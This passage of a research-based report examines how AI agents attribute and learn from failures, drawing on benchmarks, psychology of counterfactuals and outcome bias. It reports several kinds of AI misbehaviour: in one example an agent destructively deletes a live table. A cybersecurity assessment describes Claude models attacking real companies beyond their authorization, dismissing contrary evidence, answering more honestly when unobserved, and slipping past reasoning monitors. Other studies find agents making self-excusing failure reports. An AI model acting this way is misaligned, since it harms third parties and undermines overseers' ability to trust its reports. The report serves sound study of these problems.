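| Who&When, all records, best result (Deng and colleagues) | All lengths | 52.7% |
| Who&When, longest records, same method and model (Deng and colleagues) | 33–130 steps | 17.2% |
| 300 text records from *Who&When Pro*, best result (Deng and colleagues) | All lengths | 80.3% |

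The score of 80.3% does not mean the problem is nearly solved. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model a whole record and a plain question, it found the faulty step in 69.7% of the records with inserted errors but in only 17.9% of the original ones. An inserted error may stand out against the correct steps before it, whereas a natural failure can contain several overlapping mistakes. Small differences between models on the longer records also mean little. The percentages for those records are consistent with a test set of 28, so the gap between 25% and 39% would be only four records.

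Determining why a step was wrong remained harder than finding the step. On the records with inserted errors, Deng and colleagues' method identified the right type of error in only 34–41% of cases, depending on the model.

Better diagnoses did improve later work. Deng and colleagues took an existing system that writes reusable instructions from past attempts and replaced its failure analysis with their own method. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Because they changed nothing else in the system, this is better evidence than the correlation in BenchTrace, though it covers only spreadsheets.

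Models may also contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of small models as they read the records. For one model with 7 billion weights, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of the shorter records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on records with the faulty step marked. It may have learned patterns in the test set, such as where errors tend to occur.

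### When there is no single right step

People do not always agree on the decisive error either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 220 failures. Before discussion, the experts' agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as inherent to the problem, and its test set includes the reasons experts gave for each choice.

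Some disagreements come from the definition. Chen and colleagues hold that if a later part of the system is supposed to catch a mistake, the decisive step is the one where it fails to. Suppose the company had a second agent that approved every deletion. On this definition, the decisive error would be the approval just before step 7, because the table could still have survived until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it would still be step 5. Both answers are useful, since the first leads to a better approval process and the second to a better habit of checking. A review can report both if it states which definition each one uses.

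### When an agent invents the cause

An agent that stores its diagnosis and rereads it before the next attempt can keep holding a false belief. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) call this "memory confabulation", after the psychological term for mistaking something made up for a real memory.

They examined old logs of Reflexion agents in 134 simulated household environments, each with its own task. To find agents that were stuck, they measured how often the written reflections repeated themselves:

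Reflection repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ all reflections after the first

A reflection counts as a near copy if a text-comparison program gives it a similarity score of at least 0.85 out of 1. An environment counts as frozen if its rate of near copies is 0.5 or more. Of the 50 environments in which the agent wrote any reflections, 16 were frozen.

None of the 121 reflections from those 16 environments named the object the task was about. In one environment, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections from that environment discussed a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent received the correct task at the start of every attempt.

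Failing to name the object is a rough sign of a false belief, because a reflection can be correct without naming the object, or name it and still get the cause wrong. The reflection in the tomato case was clearly false, but the count of 0 out of 121 does not prove that every reflection was.

To see whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments, erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. In two of them, the agent succeeded on the first attempt, whereas it had needed seven or eight with its reflections, so memory seems to have been harmful there. In the other 14, the agent failed all ten attempts even without memory, which the researchers attribute to a lack of ability.

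That last conclusion is uncertain because the paper reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the frozen environments in the original logs, but counts none of them as solved in its comparison of methods. If the agent eventually solved some of the 14 environments using its reflections, lack of ability can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then had a program do part of the diagnosis instead of the model. It searched each trajectory for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating. It added these to the prompt, along with the task and an instruction for the model to explain those failures without inventing its own interpretation. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10.

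The practical gain was smaller. The agent solved three of the 16 environments, compared with two without memory. The rise to 86% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the new prompt contained a restatement of the task and an instruction to name the exact objects.

The main runs used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. The researchers repeated the original method with GPT-4o mini, which is newer but also old by now, and all 142 reflections named the right object. But the agent still solved only two environments, and its reflections were still repetitive, with an average repetition rate of 0.53. It also had new problems, such as in one environment where the simulator could not interpret its actions because it had copied the style of its numbered plans into them. Current models are unlikely to confuse a mug with a tomato, but they may still misdiagnose subtler failures.

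### Why pass/fail feedback invites invented causes

A pass/fail result gives very little information about what went wrong. Identifying one faulty step out of 30 takes about 4.9 bits of information (log₂ 30), and a pass/fail result supplies at most one. The rest has to come from the trajectory. If the trajectory contains no clear evidence, many explanations will fit equally well, but a language model that has to write a reflection will still produce one of them and usually state it confidently.

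More detailed feedback rules out some of these explanations. A failed software test, for example, can show which input produced the wrong output. In the logs that Dixit and colleagues examined, reflections froze in 4 of 23 programming problems, where the agent received test results. They froze in 16 of 50 household environments and 55 of 67 shopping tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In over half of the frozen reflections from the shopping tasks, the agent wrote something like "I clicked the wrong item" without specifying whether the size, colour or price was wrong.

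The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because programming and shopping differ in many other ways. Detailed feedback also did not always help. When the researchers added the exact failing test to the prompt for four difficult programming problems, the agent solved two of them, the same number as before.

A correct solution can also make a reflection more specific. In *SAMULE*, Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) had a model compare each failed plan with a valid one before writing its reflection. They argue that without this comparison, Reflexion tends to produce general advice that is little use on complex tasks. Since a valid plan is rarely available in real work, they used these reflections to train a second model to write reflections without one.

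### What evidence a review should quote

The record should include what the agent read as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues found that a reviewing agent identified the decisive step in 30% of failures when it had the full record, including the instructions and messages each component received. Without those inputs and the description of the system, it identified the step in only 17%. Giving the reviewer the correct answer to the task raised accuracy from 26% to 30%. Even the full record can leave several plausible causes, so it helps to check a diagnosis by rerunning the task.

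The original instructions matter because some mistakes can be found only by comparing the attempt with them. Zhao and colleagues had a model read unfinished attempts and judge whether they had already gone irreversibly wrong. It caught 18% of such cases when given only the name of the task, and 29% when also given the main requirements.

For the deleted table, a useful review would quote four things:

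- **The request**, which concerned the test database.
- **What the agent had already seen**, namely the lines at step 3 that name a test database and a live one.
- **The decision and the response to it**, which are the connection command at step 5 and whatever the database returned.
- **The evidence of failure**, such as a query showing that the customers' table is missing from the live database.

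A program that searches only for error messages would find none of the first three, because nothing in the trajectory produced an error. A program could still extract the relevant text if the reviewer told it to trace the deletion back to the connection and list everything the agent had read about databases before that point. The reviewer should also note what is missing from the record, which here is any command between steps 3 and 5 that would have shown which database was active.

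## Choosing which alternative to consider and what the agent could control

After tracing the table's deletion to the connection at step 5, a reviewer still has to decide what should have happened instead. The agent could have checked which database was active, asked the user before deleting anything, or copied the table first. The company could have made hourly backups or given the agent an account that couldn't delete live tables. Any of these might have prevented or reduced the loss, but only some can become useful advice for the agent.

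People choose among such alternatives in predictable ways. Language models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up similar habits.

### Why some events are easier to imagine differently

*Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) proposes that an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it has happened. In imagining these alternatives, people readily change some features of the event, called mutable features, and hold others fixed.

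When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they are especially likely to change its unusual features. In an experiment Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982, participants read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs ran a red light and hit his car. In one version, Jones had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left early. Participants then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have done. Of the answers that mentioned the time or the route, more than 80% changed the unusual one back to normal. In two preregistered studies with 684 participants, *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* replicated the related finding that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows unusual behavior.

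People also prefer to imagine improvements. When participants could change one card to reverse the result of a card game, most strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one. Drawing attention to something makes people more likely to change it. When asked how player A could have won, most participants changed A's cards, although changing the opponent's would have worked just as well. Kahneman and Miller also report exploratory evidence that people tend to change the later of two events.

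They suggest that attention helps explain why people blame victims of violence. People often describe an attack as if the attacker's actions were fixed, which makes it easy to imagine the victim acting differently. On their account, people then see whatever they can easily imagine being different as more of a cause, even if something else contributed just as much.

A trajectory could have a similar effect on a reviewer. It consists mostly of the agent's own actions, while the company's decisions about permissions and backups appear as fixed facts, if at all. In the database case, the deletion at step 7 is also the agent's last action. A reviewer with these habits would concentrate on that command and give little weight to the account settings. This prediction comes from research on people, but researchers could test it on models by describing the same failure once from the agent's side and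 once from the company's.

### Why people undo controllable actions

*The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022) describes an experiment that Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo published in 1991. Participants read about a man who was late getting home. He had chosen some of the delays, such as stopping for a drink, but had no control over others, such as a flock of sheep blocking the road. He arrived to find that his wife had just died of a heart attack. When participants imagined how things could have gone differently, they mostly changed something he had chosen to do, such as having the drink.

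The functional theory of counterfactual thinking explains this by usefulness. The man can skip the drink another time, but he can't do anything about sheep. Usefulness may not be the whole explanation, though. McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, found that people imagined changing inappropriate controllable actions more often than appropriate ones.

These participants were reading about someone else. Mercier and colleagues found that people who have just failed at a task themselves often imagine changing things they could not control. Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues attribute such differences to the information available in each role (*Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*). In four later studies, Pighin, Byrne and colleagues compared people who read about a failure with people who watched one (*Counterfactual thoughts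 by experienced, observed and narrated events*, 2011). The person who failed had chosen the harder of two tasks. Readers wished the person had chosen the easier task, while observers and people who performed the task themselves thought of other ways to solve the hard one.

This difference could matter when one model reviews another's work. A reviewer that receives only a short summary of the database accident might conclude that the agent should have refused the job. Refusing would have prevented the accident, but that advice doesn't help anyone change a table safely. A reviewer with the full trajectory has enough information to suggest a better way of doing the job.

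Supporters of the functional theory have also noted that "controllable" is ambiguous. *Do episodic counterfactual thoughts focus on personally controllable action?* (2017) distinguishes locus (whether a cause lies in the person or outside) from controllability (whether the person could have changed it). Earlier studies had mixed the two. When people had caused a situation themselves, their counterfactuals focused more on themselves, but not much more on things they could control.

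The distinction is useful for agents because they often can't control an internal cause or can control an external one. A model's weakness at reading long files is internal, but the model can't remove it during a task. The choice of active database was external because someone else had made it, but the agent could have checked which database was active and acted accordingly. Reviewing only whether the agent or the environment was at fault would miss what the agent could control.

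### The easiest event to undo, the main cause and the best prevention

The event people most easily imagine undoing often differs from the one they consider the cause. In *Counterfactual Thought*, Byrne (2016) describes a version of the Jones story in which a drunk driver swerves across the road and hits Jones on his unusual route home. People name the drunk driver as the cause, but their "if only" thoughts are about the route. Byrne explains that people look for causes among things strongly associated with the outcome, as drunk driving is with crashes. When they think counterfactually, they look for a way to prevent the outcome, and they often find it in an enabling condition, something that made the outcome possible without being its main cause.

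Controllability also affects which alternative people consider. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) wrote scenarios with both a cause and an enabling condition and varied which of them someone could control. When only one was controllable, participants more often imagined that one being different.

Thinking about alternatives may not be the best way to identify a cause. In *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, Mandel (2003) asked 192 students to recall a conflict with another person. Some thought about what they or the other person could have done differently, and others about what that person had actually done. They then rated how far that person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame and had control. The two groups gave similar ratings overall, but for conflicts from the past month, those who thought about what had actually happened gave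 stronger ratings.

The database case has a different answer to each question:

- **The easiest event to undo** is probably the deletion at step 7, because it came last and did the visible damage.
- **The main cause** is the unchecked connection to the live database at step 5.
- **The best prevention** is arguably an account that can't delete live tables. It would stop this accident and others like it, even if the agent forgot to check.

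The agent can't issue itself a safer account, so the best way to prevent the failure is not the best lesson for the agent. A reviewer therefore has to ask separately what caused the failure, what would best prevent it, and which part of that prevention the agent could carry out.

### A test of control

An alternative was controllable if the agent could have chosen it with the tools, information and permissions it had at the time. A reviewer can test this with three questions:

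1. **Was it within reach?** The agent needed a tool that could do it, and enough time.
2. **Was the need for it visible?** Something the agent had already read, or would have read in the normal course of the task, must have pointed to it.
3. **Was it permitted?** The agent's instructions and the rules it worked under must have allowed it.

The table applies the test to alternatives in the database case.

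| Alternative | Within reach? | Need visible? | Permitted? | Use in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check which database is active at step 5 | Yes, with one command | Yes, from step 3 | Yes | Lesson for the agent |
| Ask the user before deleting at step 7 | Yes, if the user was available | Yes, because the choice of database was still unconfirmed | Yes | Possible lesson, but it costs the user time |
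| Copy the table before deleting it | Probably | Yes, because a deletion is hard to reverse | Unclear if the table contains customer data | Question for the company |
| Delete the live database's entry from the shared settings file | Yes | Partly | No, because other people use the file | Reject |
| Decline the task | Yes | No, because the request was routine | Yes | Reject |
| Use an account that can't delete live tables | No | Only if the agent had seen its permissions | Not without the company's approval | Report to the company |
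| Make backups every hour | No | No | No | Report to the company |

Asking whether the agent could have seen the danger at the time guards against hindsight. Suppose the settings file had named only the test database, and an engineer had redirected that name to the live one an hour earlier. The agent could still have run a check, and nobody would have objected, but nothing it had read would have suggested that it should. A reviewer who knows about the deletion may still find the danger obvious.

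Permission matters because a reviewer who considers only the outcome may favor alternatives that give the agent more power. For example, taking the live database offline would have protected the customers' table, but an agent that stored this as a lesson might do more damage than the original mistake did.

The test doesn't always give a clear yes or no. The agent couldn't change its own permissions, but it could have told someone that they were too broad. Whether it should have depends on whether it had seen those permissions. When an alternative fails the test, a smaller one within it may still pass, and that is often reporting the problem.

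### When to imagine a worse outcome

Most reviews focus on how an attempt could have gone better. An agent can also learn from considering how it could have gone worse, particularly when a safeguard limited the damage or the attempt succeeded by luck.

"At least there was a backup" is informative if the reviewer then asks how much protection the backup gave. It was six hours old. If the company makes one backup a day, the same mistake could have lost the company almost 24 hours of data, so the timing was fairly lucky. The agent should therefore check both that a backup exists and how old it is, and the company has a reason to make backups more often.

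The same thought can become an excuse. After reports that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, some politicians and media figures argued that Saddam Hussein would have treated the prisoners worse. Byrne notes that in experiments, this kind of defense has made people more tolerant of human rights violations. An agent that writes "the backup limited the damage" and stops there is using a true statement as a similar excuse.

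Near misses are harder to notice because nothing bad happened. In people, closeness itself prompts counterfactual thinking. Xie and Beck describe an experiment where readers produced more counterfactuals for a traveler who missed a plane by five minutes than for one who missed it by an hour, although both had tried equally hard to arrive on time. They also mention evidence that closeness matters less, or not at all, to people who experience the events themselves.

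Byrne describes pilots who, after nearly having an accident, thought about what they should have done differently and made specific plans to avoid another near miss. By contrast, tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia thought far more about how things could have been worse and regarded themselves as lucky. They could have done little to prepare for another tsunami, so it was reasonable to take comfort in that thought. But Byrne notes that people who console themselves this way miss the chance to learn from mistakes, and for the pilots that loss would have outweighed the comfort.

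An agent is usually closer to the pilots' position, since it will probably face similar tasks again. A reviewer can catch lucky successes by asking what prevented a loss each time the agent succeeds. For example, the agent might skip the check when the test database happens to be active. If the agent's own check prevented the loss, the agent should keep checking. If a safeguard prevented it, someone should confirm that the safeguard will be there next time. If only chance prevented it, the agent should learn the same lesson as after the deletion, because treating the success as evidence that the check is unnecessary would make it complacent.

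### Whether agents excuse or blame themselves

A reviewer may judge its own failure differently from someone else's, even with the same evidence. In one such pattern, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry, people explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character or ability. The students in Mandel's study showed a related bias. On a scale from −3 to +3, they agreed more that the other person had caused the conflict (0.71 on average) than that they had caused it themselves (−0.29).

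Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this pattern in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures with no definite cause. In half of them, the fault could lie with an agent or with the person who instructed it. In a coding case, for example, the program might contain a bug or the request might have been too vague. In the other half, one agent had planned the work and another had carried it out.

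The researchers gave each record to a model twice and changed only the instructions about its role. The model reviewed the failure as its own in the actor role and as an outside auditor in the observer role. Each time, it had to attribute the failure either to the agent (an internal cause) or to an external cause.

| Model | Human and agent: answer changed with role | Human and agent: blamed the agent in both roles | Two agents: answer changed with role | Two agents: blamed the agent in both roles |
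|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 94% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 72% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 79% | 28% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 83% | 39% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 74% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 51% | 32% | 32% |

Most of the changes went in the direction the theory predicts. In the human-agent cases, GPT-5 changed its answer 23 times, and in 22 of them it blamed circumstances when it was the actor and the agent when it was the observer. Random inconsistency would produce changes in both directions about equally often, so it can't explain that result. GPT-5.1 changed its answer only six times in those cases, five of them in the predicted direction, and six changes are too few to rule out chance.

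GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 human-agent cases and never blamed the person in both. When the other party was another agent, it blamed the agent under review in both roles in 42 cases and the other agent in 32. This looks more like deference to people than general self-blame. Li and colleagues also describe it as a tendency to fault the agent and not the human user.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.1, which wrote the cases as well as judging them, wrote human-agent failures in which the agent really did seem more at fault. The other five models shared the tendency, blaming the agent in 51–83% of those cases, but they judged the same material. The cases have no correct answer, so the figures show a strong tendency to blame the agent but not how many of the judgments were wrong.

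This suggests that when a prompt such as "explain your mistake" asks a model to review itself, the model may make excuses because it is cast as the actor, or accept blame for an unclear request because the other party is a human user. In the database case, the request clearly specified the test database, so the user was not at fault. If the user had written only "change the table", the agent would have to mention that the request was unclear for its review to be fair.

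### Training a model to attribute failures consistently

Li and colleagues also trained a model, ReTAS (reasoning via thesis, antithesis and synthesis), to give the same attribution in either role. The model first states the explanation its role suggests, such as "I didn't receive the data I needed". It then checks that explanation against the evidence, and finally settles on a cause and a next action.

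Training requires cases with a known cause, so the researchers used questions about financial reports and requests to write database queries. One stage of the system retrieved information and a later stage used it to answer. The researchers labeled a failure external if necessary information was missing, and internal if the information was sufficient but the answer was wrong. They also included correct answers so that the model could learn to report that nothing had failed.

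GPT-5.1 wrote example reviews that started from opposite roles but reached the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃

where R₁ rewards the correct format, R₂ the correct attribution and R₃ the correct final answer. The table compares the result with the same model before training. A self-excusing change means that the model blamed circumstances as the actor but the agent as the observer.

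| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct attribution, finance | Self-excusing changes, finance | Correct attribution, databases | Self-excusing changes, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in two roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three-step reasoning in the prompt, no training | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The final answers' F1 score, which measures how well they match the correct answers, also rose from 62.5 to 72.1 on the finance questions and from 55.1 to 63.5 on the database queries. Without the reward for correct attribution, self-excusing changes on the finance questions rose from 5.4% to 16.8%, so rewarding correct answers alone did not remove the bias.

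On the database queries, ReTAS still changed its attribution with the role in 21.9% of cases, counting changes in every direction. Its attribution accuracy there may also be less impressive than it looks, because 672 of the 1,034 database cases in the evaluation set were correct answers. If the accuracy figure covers all of them, a model that always reported no failure would have been right 65% of the time. The prompts for the two-role comparison also explicitly asked for a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of the apparent bias in these tests may be the model following instructions.

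The labels also show why an agent may need to act on a problem it didn't cause. If information is missing because of an earlier stage, the trained model can search for more once it notices the gap.

### An apparent excuse with another explanation

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports what at first looked like strong evidence that agents excuse themselves. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from certifying materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan inserted a fault at one step, and each agent filed a report in which it could name the fault's suspected origin.

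When each agent represented a different company, agents using GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified the origin in 37.2% of cases where another company was responsible, but in only 6.1% of cases where their own was. For agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%. These gaps alone do not show that the agents were protecting their companies.

Distance from the fault explained the difference. An agent at the step where the fault entered finds it already present in the material it receives, so it naturally looks for the origin further back. Arslan checked this by comparing runs in which all six agents belonged to one company with runs in which they belonged to three. Company boundaries made little difference to accuracy when position was held constant. For faults one step away from the agent, accuracy in the two kinds of run was 97.7% and 97.6% at one position, 5.4% and 1.6% at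 another, and 16.4% and 17.3% at a third.

This explanation can't account for Li and colleagues' main result, because their models saw the same record in both roles. It still matters for studies of self-reviews in ordinary work, where an agent and its reviewer rarely have the same information, and what looks like an excuse may be a sensible inference from limited information.

Arslan's study also shows how one agent's attribution can mislead another. When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had proposed the true origin, an auditor reading their reports found it only 4.1% of the time. When given the original documentation instead, the same auditor found it in 60.3% of those cases. Deleting only the clause that named a suspected origin from the reports raised its accuracy to 45.2%. Newer auditors also improved, and GPT-5 went from 5.0% to 28.1% in a smaller sample.

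Deleting the clause lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agents had suggested the true origin. Going by these figures, deletion helps overall if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about 26% of the time. In a second simulation, based on software delivery, there was no such drop, so the threshold depends on the task. Where the agent's diagnosis is often wrong, a second reviewer should read the evidence before seeing the diagnosis.

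### Blameless review and its critics

After an outage, software teams often hold a blameless review, also called a blameless postmortem. The participants assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew. They then look for conditions that made the mistake easy, such as a confusing display, a missing check or an account with too much access. An engineer who expects punishment has a reason to leave things out, and replacing that engineer wouldn't fix the confusing display for the next one.

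In a blameless review of the deleted table, the agent would ask why the live and test databases had tables with the same name and why a routine task came with permission to delete live data. It would also record that it skipped the check, because the account would be inaccurate otherwise. It would not call itself careless or unreliable, since that would add nothing to the explanation.

Critics object that blameless reviews can hide responsibility. If reviewers always conclude that "the process failed", nobody has to change anything, and a reckless decision can look the same as a reasonable one. With AI agents, a company could blame a bad setting and never correct the model's poor judgment, or blame the model and leave the bad setting in place.

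The objection is strong against vague reviews, but a review can avoid blame and still be specific. It can name each decision that contributed to the mistake, who could have changed it, and who will change it now. The test of control helps identify these people because an alternative outside the agent's control is often within someone else's.

### A case with shared causes

A review may need to examine both the agent's surroundings and its decisions. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into fictional targets. Their instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

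The models had no control over the misconfiguration and, at first, no reason to suspect it. But as they worked, they came across considerable evidence that the systems they could reach were real. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss or misread this evidence in ways that favored continuing, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion, but stopped its attack when it eventually realized the mistake.

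The models could not have isolated the environment, but they could have taken the evidence seriously. Their permissions were less clear because the instructions didn't specify which systems the exercise covered, but the models still weren't authorized to attack a real company. When Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's record with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

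In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The July account was right about the misconfiguration but too lenient about the models' decisions, the kind of error that critics of blameless review worry about.

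Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, and they would also have been avoided or cut short if the models had stopped when the evidence warranted it. Both counterfactuals can be true without weakening each other, so it would be a mistake to divide the responsibility into percentages that add up to 100. Anthropic addressed both problems by securing its environments, setting requirements for outside partners, and adding tests for the models' behavior. It has also arranged for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, which is important because Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models.

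Two findings in the assessment bear on using an agent's own account as evidence. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also found that new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. As in Arslan's study, a reviewer that reads the agent's explanation alongside the evidence can repeat the agent's mistake.

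## Telling a bad decision from bad luck

An agent can choose its most reliable tool and still have it fail. If another permitted tool was available, a reviewer who knows about the failure may think the need for it was obvious, and could write "I should have used the other tool" even though the original choice was sound. To avoid drawing the wrong lesson from bad luck, a reviewer has to judge the decision separately from its result, which people find difficult.

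### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

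Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said the result shouldn't count, yet those seven still showed the bias. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the effect in a preregistered study with 692 people.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. In a counterfactual review, then, learning that another option would have worked can make a sound choice look worse.

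Judging a decision by its result is often a sensible rule of thumb, because a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds. Baron and Hershey point out that people learn what is in an unknown deck by drawing cards from it, but learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back. The bias is counting a bad outcome against a decision when the reviewer already knows the odds.

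### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of the odds, because an event seems more predictable once they know that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some also read a sentence, often false, stating which outcome had happened. Students without this sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

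Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than without this instruction. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought important. Those who had read that the British won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses.

An agent with hindsight bias might write "I should have known that the tool would fail." An agent with outcome bias might correctly write that the tool had a 10% chance of failing, but still call the choice a mistake because the tool failed. Fischhoff notes that a decision-maker who overestimates how predictable a failure was can do little but berate himself. Such a decision-maker may also learn less, since a past that seems unsurprising gives him no reason to change his beliefs. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias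 Research* (2025) describes underestimating how much one has to learn in this way as a form of overconfidence.

### Two measures of regret

A review can confuse two quantities. Hindsight regret compares the agent's result with the best result that any available action would have produced in the circumstances that turned out to be real. Expected loss compares the average result the agent could expect from its choice with the average it could expect from the best choice, given what it knew. If the agent chose action *a*, the real circumstances were *s*, the agent's information was *I*, and *u* is the value of a result, then:

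Hindsight regret = max_b *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

Expected loss = max_b E[*u*(*b*) | *I*] − E[*u*(*a*) | *I*]

Here max_b means the highest value over all available actions *b*, and E the expected value. Only expected loss measures the quality of the decision.

Suppose tool A succeeded in 216 of its last 240 runs and tool B in 144 of 240. To estimate their reliability, an agent can start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any runs. The estimate is then (successes + 1) ÷ (runs + 2), or 217/242 ≈ 0.897 for A and 145/242 ≈ 0.599 for B. If a successful run is worth 1 and a failed run 0, the two measures can give opposite verdicts:

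| What happens | Hindsight regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses A and it succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| The agent uses A and it fails, but B would have worked | 1 | 0 |
| The agent uses B and it succeeds | 0 | 0.30 |
| The agent uses B and it fails, but A would have worked | 1 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the claim "If I had used B, the task would have succeeded" is true, but it is no reason to use B next time. One more failure lowers A's estimated reliability only from 0.897 to 217/243 ≈ 0.893, still far above B's. The agent may therefore be right to change nothing after the review.

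The deleted customer table was a different kind of case. Suppose that checking the connection takes one minute, deleting the live table loses the company 600 minutes of work, and the agent should have put the chance that the live database was active at 5%. Skipping the check saves one minute but loses an expected 30 minutes of work, for a net expected loss of 29 minutes. The expected loss is still 29 minutes if the test database turns out to be active, although hindsight regret is then zero because the agent saved a minute.

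### Lessons written after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models turn chance results into bad lessons. The experiment used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed a success rate of 80–93% for the better tool and 50–70% for the worse one. The gap was always too large for one more result to change which tool had the better record.

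Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run. The agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the run either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A model then read the run and wrote a lesson, using instructions adapted slightly from ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents introduced in 2025. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model is told to think about why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future.

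Next, a new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. The memory item was the lesson from that run, a lesson from a run with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the work. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the experiment. The experiment covered 11 endpoints (each a model as run by a particular provider) and produced 90,084 valid answers.

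After the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% both for models given an irrelevant fact and for models given a lesson written from a success.

News of the failure might make a model switch even without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore calculated an interaction contrast, which measures how much more the previous result affects the choice when the model has a lesson than when it has an irrelevant fact. If *Y* is the percentage of answers that name the worse tool, then:

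Interaction = (*Y* after failure − *Y* after success, with the lesson) − (*Y* after failure − *Y* after success, with the irrelevant fact)

= (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The second bracket is the effect of the news alone, which was tiny. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points.

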